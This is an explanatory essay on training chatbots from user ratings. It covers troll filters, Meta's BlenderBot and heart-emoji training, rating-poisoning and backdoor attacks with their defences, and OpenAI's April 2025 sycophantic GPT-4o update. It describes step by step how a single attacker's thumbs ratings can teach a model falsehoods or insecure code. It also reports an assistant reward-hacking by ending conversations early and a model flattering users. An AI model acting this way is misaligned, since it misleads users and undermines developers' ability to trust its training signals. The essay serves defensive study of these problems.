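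A company with a hundred thousand ratings could lose half of its good data with less harm than a benchmark with 200 examples could. The larger concern is whose ratings it would lose. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They consider much of these annotators' input to be noise, so the new verdicts may well be better. But a filter with effects this large partly determines what the assistant will learn, and developers should check which opinions it removes.

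### When the filters trusted the wrong users

Every filter that removed messages or users raised the error rate against gaslight trolls. The rate was 21% without a filter and between 28% and 38% with the methods that used the user's record. Another method, which blends each label with the classifier's own prediction during training and removes nothing, stayed at 21%. Perfect removal would have lowered the rate to 5%, so the honest labels contained enough information to do the task well.

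Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. If every subtle insult in a model's training data is labelled "safe", the model will predict that the next one is safe too. The troll's label then matches the prediction and earns a high trust score, while a helper who correctly marks a message as unsafe may look suspicious. The filter for single messages caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed was good data.

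That doesn't explain the worst result. According to Ju and colleagues, the filter that removed whole users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and removed no good ones, yet the error rate rose to 38%. They don't say why. One possibility is that the small validation set they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training also contained the trolls' labels.

Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic. A group that wanted a chatbot to accept a particular type of veiled insult would probably concentrate on material that few other users rate. Collecting more user feedback would do little to expose the group, but a modest number of correct labels from paid annotators on that material might.

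### A test on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. For several values of α, the score that included the user's other messages raised fewer false alarms than a filter that looked at each message separately, at the same recall (the share of bad messages found).

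This confirms that bad messages tend to come from the same people, but it is a weak test of whether the method can detect dishonest teaching. The users in this data had not labelled their own messages, so there were no false labels to find. Ju and colleagues replaced the trust in a label with an existing safety classifier's estimate of whether the message was safe. They were therefore testing whether the method could find rude people, who may still give honest feedback, as the ratings on the BlenderBot site suggest. They also did not train a chatbot on the filtered data in this test.

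Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study repeated rounds of learning, so they could not say whether errors would build up or correct themselves. Errors could become entrenched if the filter misses some trolls in one round and the developer uses the resulting model to judge users in the next. The trolls' labels would then agree with the model's predictions more often, and the helpers' labels would agree less often.

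### What Meta did with the conversations

In June 2023, Xu and colleagues introduced BlenderBot 3x, which Meta had trained on the public's conversations. By then there were over 353,000 conversations, with more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The team first trained a reward model to predict whether people would consider a reply good, and tested it on replies on which three crowdworkers had agreed.

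A reward model that learned only from users' ratings was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with cross-validated predictions raised this to 82.0%, eliminating about one error in fifteen. Training on about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings to those gave 89.2%. In a separate comparison, 1,931 crowdworker labels gave 82.5%, slightly more than about 80,000 unfiltered user ratings did. Crowdworkers also judged the test examples, which favours models trained on their labels, but the gap is large.

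The filter probably helped much less here than on SafetyMix because there was less deliberate mislabelling to remove. Half of SafetyMix's users were trolls, and ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. On the BlenderBot site, much of the disagreement was probably honest, and removing users who disagree does not make an ambiguous reply easier to judge.

Meta then trained the full-sized chatbot in three rounds. The reward model and an updated safety classifier labelled replies as good or bad for preference tuning. The team threw out positive examples from users who had produced unsafe ones. They also analysed some errors, found that the reward model was missing faults such as repeated phrases and poor punctuation, and added simple rules to catch them before the second round. This small audit found errors that a filter for bad users was not designed to find.

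Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies to be good, rising to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the three rounds. The public also liked more of the new chatbot's replies (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and disliked fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%), although users called slightly more of them nonsensical or repetitive. These results are good evidence that a developer can learn from a partly hostile public if it also pays for careful labels. But they leave Ju and colleagues' question about repeated learning unanswered, because all three rounds used conversations Meta had already collected, and it did not release the chatbot to gather new feedback between rounds.

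When a smaller version of the chatbot was trained on which replies were good, its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe. Training the chatbot on direct examples of changing the subject in unsafe conversations, but not in safe ones, raised the share to 99.6%, as measured by their safety classifier, with little loss of quality.

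### Trust scores when several people judge the same answer

Another way to estimate trust is to have several paid annotators judge the same answers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with a provisional view of which answer in each pair is better and calculate how often each annotator gets it right. They then revise that view, relying more on the accurate annotators, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. They also record each annotator's habits, such as calling too many ties, so an annotator with a consistent bias can still be informative.

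Their version of DPO then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. The weight never falls below half of its maximum, so even an evenly split vote has some influence. The method would be hard to apply directly to thumb ratings, since a chatbot's user is normally the only person who rates a given reply. Ju and colleagues had to use a model's predictions in place of other annotators, so their filters could fail on a subject the model misunderstood.

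### Honest reactions that teach the wrong thing

Even a perfect troll detector would not settle what honest users' reactions measure. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the released BlenderBot conversations to train models that predicted how users would react. For each new reply, a smaller BlenderBot generated 20 candidates and the software chose the one with the best predicted reaction.

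When the target was any reply from the user, the share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Provoking people is one way to keep them talking. When the target was a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% of responses were controversial and 6% unfriendly. The choice of signal made a large difference even though the users and conversations were the same. Pang and colleagues did not release the new versions to collect more feedback, though they hoped that doing so might correct some of the side effects.

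Meta later trained its main assistant, Meta AI, on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which used the heart emoji that people attach to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the heart model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team left adversarial examples in and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

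In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell 16%. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, compared with 0.72% for the baseline. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant had learned to end conversations early, a clear case of reward hacking. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

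A filter for bad users would not have prevented this, because the people who gave the hearts meant them. Giving hearts a third of that weight reduced the loss of helpfulness to 4% and stopped the repeated goodbyes, but the gain in hearts fell to 9.7%. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that the assistant can still say goodbye when the user is ready to leave.

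## One user's poisoned ratings and the statistical defences

Half of the simulated users in Ju and colleagues' tests were trolls. A real attacker would usually belong to a tiny minority, and might want the assistant to repeat one particular falsehood rather than get worse in general. Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether one such attacker could change a model for everyone using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

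### How a thumbs-up can teach a falsehood

Users can't write the assistant's answers, so they can reward a false statement only after the assistant has made it. A model will rarely describe the habitat of an animal that doesn't exist, which leaves an attacker with little to upvote. A prompt that always produced the false answer wouldn't help the attacker much either, because training could hardly make that answer more probable.

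The attacker therefore words the request so that the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, ideally about equally often. The attacker gives the false answers a thumbs-up and the true ones a thumbs-down, and repeats this many times. When the developer next tunes the model on users' ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to requests like the attacker's. The attack succeeds if this change carries over to ordinary questions about the same subject.

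Getting a model to vary in this way is easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, included the false statement in 68% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only for this step and did not retrain it.

In the main experiments, the researchers tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them supplied by the simulated attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, and stood in for honest users' ratings. The attacker tried to teach the model facts about invented animals, false financial news (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day), or the habit of writing code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate.

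### Large effects on multiple choice, small ones on open questions

Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false statement about an invented animal over a correct one 5% of the time. Afterwards the rate was 51%, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question that other people would ask. When Hillel and colleagues instead wrote false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the rate was 97%.

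With financial news, the model chose the false headline 81% of the time, up from 34%. The starting figure was high because small models often guess when asked ambiguous questions about markets. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Its score on a short general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only the model's overall ability would probably have missed the attack.

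But people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animals or the news, the model went back to its old answers, even when 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. An attacker could not realistically supply half of all feedback to a large service.

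Preference tuning can teach a model new facts that it repeats in open answers. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, the model repeated them in 93% of its open answers. Rating the model's own varied answers teaches false answers much less effectively. Multiple choice is easier to attack, probably in part because the question already contains the false statement and the model only has to favour it.

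The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open coding tasks and chose in 53% of multiple-choice questions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write this code and only had to be trained to choose it, whereas a fact about an invented animal was new to it. If so, ratings are more dangerous when they strengthen an existing bad behaviour than when they introduce a false fact. The coding examples in the paper all involve connecting to the same website, so it is unclear how widely the behaviour spread.

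The effect also depended on the tuning method. When DPO replaced KTO, with the same 10% share of poisoned data, the model chose the false statement about the animals 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%. The difference suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal, although they tested only one DPO setting.

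The researchers did not attack a commercial system or test any defences, and companies may already filter ratings in ways that would stop this attack. They also tuned the model only once, so the study does not show whether the falsehood would become entrenched. That could happen if people who know nothing about the subject later gave the false answer a thumbs-up because it sounded plausible.

### Why honest ratings do not dilute the attack

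An attacker can supply most of the ratings on a rarely rated topic while contributing only a small share of all ratings. Suppose that only 5 out of 10,000 honest ratings concern a certain topic, and an attacker adds 100 false ratings about it. The attacker has supplied 1% of all the ratings but 95% of those on the topic. The other 9,995 honest ratings would outweigh the false ones if they concerned the same question, but they might be about recipes or spreadsheets and contain no evidence against the attacker's claim.

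To reduce the attacker's share of the ratings on the topic to half, the developer would need 100 honest ratings about it, which at the same rate means collecting 200,000 ratings in total. A popular topic is much safer. If 5% of honest ratings were about it, there would be 500 of them, and the attacker's 100 would make up only 17% of the topic's ratings.

In the financial news tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean examples push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the attack. The test was probably easier than a real attack on the same headlines would be, because UltraFeedback covers a wide range of subjects, whereas a popular assistant would receive many honest ratings of answers about share prices.

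Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in the documents that developers use to train models from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had over 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

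When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But their attacker wrote whole training examples, which a user who can only click thumbs up or down can't do. A backdoor is also an extreme case of an obscure topic, because honest text almost never contains the trigger and so rarely counteracts the poison. Developers therefore can't use the figure of 250 to judge how many false ratings are dangerous. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. More training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

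Earlier theoretical work seems to suggest the opposite. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the number of preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. The two results probably differ because they concern different goals. In the theoretical work, the attacker wants the model to adopt a whole set of chosen behaviours, so the added pairs must outweigh clean data on many subjects at once. An attacker who wants to change one rare answer has much less clean data to outweigh.

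### Corrections for random mistakes

Much of the research on unreliable feedback concerns unintentional mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimated from earlier studies that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are wrong, meaning they disagree with a more reliable judge such as an expert. To measure the harm, they had a large reward model label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, reversed some of the labels, and used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter model on the pairs.

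They then measured how often the tuned model's answer beat the untuned model's, according to the same reward model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong. Filtering out low-confidence pairs reduced the harm from some kinds of error, but a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did not.

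These results suggest that 1% of false labels would hardly matter if they were honest mistakes, which Gao and colleagues simulated by spreading errors across the whole dataset. They don't show that the same is true when an attacker puts all the false labels on one topic.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a more mathematical approach. They assumed that each label is wrong with the same probability e, which must be below one half, and changed the DPO loss for each pair to

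[ (1 − e) · loss(as labelled) − e · loss(reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

where loss(reversed) is what the loss would be if the label were the other way round. The second term subtracts the effect that wrong labels would have on average, and the division restores the right scale.

For example, suppose that 20% of labels are wrong, and that the model already favours the better answer by a reward margin of 1. This margin is β times the difference between the two r values in the DPO formula. The ordinary loss is then −log σ(1) = 0.313 if the label is right and −log σ(−1) = 1.313 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is

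- (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020 if the label is right
- (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647 if the label is wrong

Since 80% of labels are right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the loss with a clean label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the corrected average equals the clean-label loss for every margin and every e below one half.

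The correction makes training noisier. Wrong labels multiply the paper's bound on the trained model's error by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the share of labels that are wrong. That factor is about 1.7 when 20% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a developer with 40% wrong labels would need about 25 times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with clean ones. The developer also has to know e, or try several values and keep the one that works best. In tests on film reviews and chatbot conversations with randomly reversed labels, the corrected method did better than ordinary DPO and the other methods tested.

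An attacker breaks the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose that the developer sets e to 0.2 because about 20% of all labels are wrong, but that an attacker has made 95% of the labels wrong on one topic. The average corrected loss on that topic is then

1.25 · loss(false answer preferred) − 0.25 · loss(true answer preferred)

whereas ordinary DPO would give these two losses weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Both methods push the model towards the false answer, but the corrected one pushes harder. Ordinary DPO would stop once the margin implied a 95% preference for the false answer. The corrected loss keeps falling however far the model goes, so only some other limit, such as the end of training, would stop it. A correction that works perfectly for honest mistakes can therefore make a concentrated attack worse.

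### Labels that an attacker chooses to reverse

Yang and colleagues explain mathematically why chosen errors do more harm than random ones. They studied a simple kind of model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one label in such a model always shifts the training update by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on how the two answers differ. Random reversals mostly weaken what the model correctly learns, but an attacker who can read the dataset can look for reversals whose shifts together teach the model something new. Ordinary users lack that access, but they can also concentrate their influence by choosing what to ask about and which answers to rate.

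In October 2026, the same team proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The developer first chooses K, the largest number of labels an attacker might have reversed. Software then measures how much reversing each label would change training, and removes the K pairs whose reversal would change it most. It does not try to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

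The team tested this on 160,000 preference pairs after reversing 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest potential effect, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO. Removing the K pairs reduced it to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This is close to the best case for the defence, because the attacker targeted the same pairs that the defence removes.

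An attacker who picked reversals to move the model towards a particular target was much harder to stop. In that test, the team also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty alone, the distance was 0.130. Removing the K pairs as well, 48,000 in all, reduced it to 0.118, an improvement of 9.3%, so most of the damage remained.

The defence's mathematical guarantee holds only if K is at least as large as the true number of reversed labels. If the developer sets K too high, the software removes more honest pairs than necessary. In further tests with fewer reversed labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The defence also removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, and honest pairs of this kind can be especially informative.

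The method might do little against Hillel and colleagues' attack. A true and a false sentence about the same subject can have similar features, so the software might classify the pair as harmless and keep it. The main tests also used simple models with 384 features, and the team reports only preliminary experiments with more complex ones.

### Searching for unusual pairs

Another defence is to look for examples in a dataset that seem out of place. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested six such detectors on poisoned preferences for an image generator. In their attack, the attacker submits pairs of images for other people to judge. One image in each pair is clearly better, but the attacker has slightly altered its pixels. People see a normal picture, while the software that converts images into numbers for the reward model treats it as similar to a different picture,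 such as one of strawberries. Honest judges pick the better image, and the reward model learns that requests for fruit should produce strawberries.

Poisoning 2% of the training pairs made the attacker's chosen feature appear in up to 97% of the images that a trigger word such as "fruit" was meant to affect. However, the attack mostly failed when the attacker tried to make one of the two generators draw cats in an anime style.

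The detectors look for poisoned pairs in three ways. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item is from the average, relative to how much clean items normally vary. An isolation forest splits the data at random many times and flags items that quickly end up alone. The last two detectors use a reward model trained on clean data, and flag pairs in which the preferred image scores surprisingly low or only slightly higher than the other image.

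The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table also gives the share of poisoned pairs that each detector caught at two false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of honest feedback that a detector wrongly flags.

| What the detector examines | Method | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
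|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image | Isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the images | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the images | Isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Score of the preferred image | Reward model | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two scores | Reward model | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

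The best detector has a respectable AUROC but little practical use. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned ones, it would catch about 48 at a 5% false positive rate and wrongly flag 490 honest pairs. If the developer removed everything it flagged, about 1.6% of the remaining pairs would be poisoned. In one of Duan and colleagues' tests, in which the attacker also controlled the labels, the reward model's bias was already at its peak when 1.5% of the pairs were poisoned. The developer would therefore discard about ten honest pairs for each poisoned one and probably still have a compromised model.

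Even the best detector's figures may be too favourable. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned images came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator's style.

Three annotators who checked 120 altered pairs for anything odd did no better than the software, together flagging only one (0.83%). Having people relabel the pairs wouldn't help either, because annotators preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs, as the attacker intended.

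Users who rate a chatbot's answers can't edit them in this way, so their poisoned ratings may be easier to find. In Hillel and colleagues' study, the attacker's requests were unusual because they already contained the false statement. Developers could search for large numbers of nearly identical requests, but the attack worked at least as well when the researchers mixed several wordings. Attackers might find it harder to evade a rule that ignores ratings of answers that repeat text from the request, but that rule would also discard many honest ratings, such as those from people who ask an assistant to correct their spelling.

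### Judging a pair by what it teaches

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, score preference pairs by their likely effect on safety rather than by how unusual they are. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety, and studied it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. The most important feature in their analysis responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. They used GPT-4o to help pick out 32 safety-related features. A pair gets a high score if the preferred answer activates the features of safe behaviour and the rejected answer activates those of unsafe behaviour.

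When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs, a new reward model trained on the rest did better on a safety test. When they instead reversed the labels of a small number of high-scoring pairs, the model's safety score fell sharply while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed. Reversing a few well-chosen labels can therefore do serious damage that a test of general quality would miss.

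The scores could also help human auditors decide which pairs to read first. But developers can only use this method for harms they already have in mind. Safety-related features would not flag a false claim about an obscure animal, and probably not a false report about share prices.

### Spreading the ratings over many accounts

Trust scores for individual users, like those Ju and colleagues tested, work best when an attacker leaves a long record of bad ratings under one name. Hillel and colleagues did not assign their poisoned ratings to accounts, so their study can't show how well this defence would work. A simple limit might be enough against a single account. If a developer used at most three ratings from each account on one topic, an attacker would need 34 accounts to give 100 poisoned ratings.

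Someone with many accounts can also hide poisoned ratings among honest ones. Suppose each account gives nine honest ratings and one poisoned one. If the honest ratings have an average trust of 0.9 and the poisoned one has a trust of 0.2, Ju and colleagues' formula with equal weights gives the poisoned rating a score of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. It passes a threshold of 0.5, though a filter that scored each rating separately would have removed it. An attacker would need 100 accounts and 1,000 ratings to give 100 poisoned ratings this way. If hardly anyone else rates answers on the topic, the accounts will also confirm each other's false claims, much as the gaslight trolls' labels did in SafetyMix.

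Most direct evidence on fake accounts comes from recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on what similar people chose. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to promote a product to a group of users who would not normally see it. Their fake accounts showed interest in both this product and another that appealed more to the group. The recommender learned to associate the two, so promoting the more appealing product also helped promote the other.

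In a dataset of about 22,000 people who had reviewed books on Amazon, ten fake accounts raised the share of targeted users who saw the promoted book among their top 20 recommendations from zero to 1.14%. Five accounts raised it to 0.38%. These increases are small, but an older attack with the same number of accounts had no effect on this recommender, and earlier research had suggested that attackers would need to control at least 1% of all users.

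Mao and colleagues then tested whether software could find the fake accounts. An established detector, which starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion to connected users and products, had an AUROC of at most 0.22. This is much worse than guessing and means that the detector usually ranked fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its rankings would have given an AUROC of at least 0.78, but a developer could not have known in advance to do that.

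A simpler detector, which checked how often the products in each account's history appear together across all users, scored between 0.56 and 0.72 against the new attack. It did worse with five fake accounts than with ten. The attackers could make their accounts harder to spot by including both products in only some of them, though this sometimes weakened the attack. A small group of fake accounts can therefore be effective and hard to find, at least in systems that learn from purchases and clicks. None of these experiments involved ratings of a chatbot's answers.

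Mao and colleagues did not test checks on registration, bot-like behaviour or unnatural activity over time. Such checks may be more useful than any statistical test of the ratings, because they make every extra account harder to obtain and don't depend on recognising a false answer. Combined with a limit on ratings per account, they would mean an attacker needed dozens of convincing accounts to deliver the 100 ratings that one person could otherwise give in an afternoon.

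## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised people for almost anything. The ratings that led it to do so came from ordinary users, not attackers. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

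The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery but did not change the model's weights. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a longer account on 2 May.

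### How the ratings changed what training rewarded

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the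 model with one change left out, which would have been the direct way to find out how much each change mattered.

An invented example shows how adding user ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the reward, the total scores are

- 1.0 · (1 − w) + 0.2 · w = 1 − 0.8w for the candid answer
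- 0.6 · (1 − w) + 0.9 · w = 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering answer

The flattering answer wins when 1.1w is greater than 0.4, which means when user ratings carry more than about 36% of the weight.

The penalty for drifting from the starting version makes the model's behaviour change more gradually than this suggests. Under the usual formula, completed training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(d/β), where d is the flattering answer's score minus the candid answer's and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model flattered users in 10% of its answers before this training.

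| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 36% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 33% |

Training almost eliminates flattery when user ratings carry no weight. At a weight of 30%, the candid answer still scores higher, but flattery is about 26 times as common as with no weight. A developer could therefore see a large change in behaviour well before the ratings outweigh the main signal.

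Changes that each look harmless can also combine to favor flattery. Suppose the candid answer starts with a lead of 0.4, the ratings reduce that lead by 0.25, and some other change reduces it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. OpenAI normally tested many small adjustments independently, combined them, and then evaluated the combined model, and only that last step could have revealed this kind of problem.

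### Honest ratings with a shared bias

Outlier detection could not have helped, because many people sincerely rewarded flattery, and it might have made things worse. Ju and colleagues' filters predicted each rating from the others. If 70% of raters liked a flattering answer and 30% disliked it, such a filter would learn that people like flattery and treat the 30% as suspicious. Removing those ratings would raise approval of the answer from 70% to 100%. A filter for whole users would remove the people who most consistently preferred candour.

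More ratings would not have corrected a bias that so many users shared. The bias could have grown if the update had stayed in place, because people who enjoy an assistant use it more and so have more chances to rate it. If 60% of users liked flattery and returned six days a week, while the other 40% disliked it and returned three days a week, the first group would supply 75% of the ratings for the next round of training, assuming everyone rated equally often per visit. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the incident shows how a round of training made the fault worse, but not how firmly later rounds would have entrenched it.

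### The checks before release

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways. Its engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH inside the company, became the April update.

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of test requests to measure skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test was a serious omission, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already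 discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also included high-stakes questions about suicide and health. The company also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track progress. A model could easily pass tests designed around malicious users and still encourage a well-meaning user's bad plan.

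OpenAI then A/B tested the candidates on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people used ChatGPT. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test seemed to confirm that the training had worked, but it had the same fault as the training signal, because both measured whether users liked the answers. A larger test would have given the same result with more confidence. In the invented example, giving ratings half of the weight instead of none raises the average user score from 0.20 to 0.43, so the new version would easily win an A/B test even though its average on the main signal would fall from 1.00 to 0.87.

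Averages from a small test can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a test with 10,000 people, that would be about seven, too few to change the average rating much even if the new version was dangerous for all of them.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful, partly to catch problems the other tests might miss. Some said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

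Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the employees are right, the team had identified the fault before release.

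OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of some testers' subjective impressions. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Human judgement was the only one of the four checks that picked up the problem, but OpenAI had no rule that gave it enough weight to stop a release. The decision was easier to criticise in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how reliable a warning like this was.

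### What the rollback left in place

Rollback was fast because OpenAI did not need to find every bad rating or know exactly which change had caused the flattery. Restoring the old weights removed everything the new version had learned. User complaints had helped show that a rollback was necessary. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company's most vocal users hated HH straight away, although its A/B testers had liked it. The users who complained in public may not have been typical, but they could explain what was wrong with the model, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

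A rollback makes a model only as good as the saved version. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Each new version mixes wanted and unwanted changes in the same weights, so the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more improvements a developer loses by rolling back far enough to remove it.

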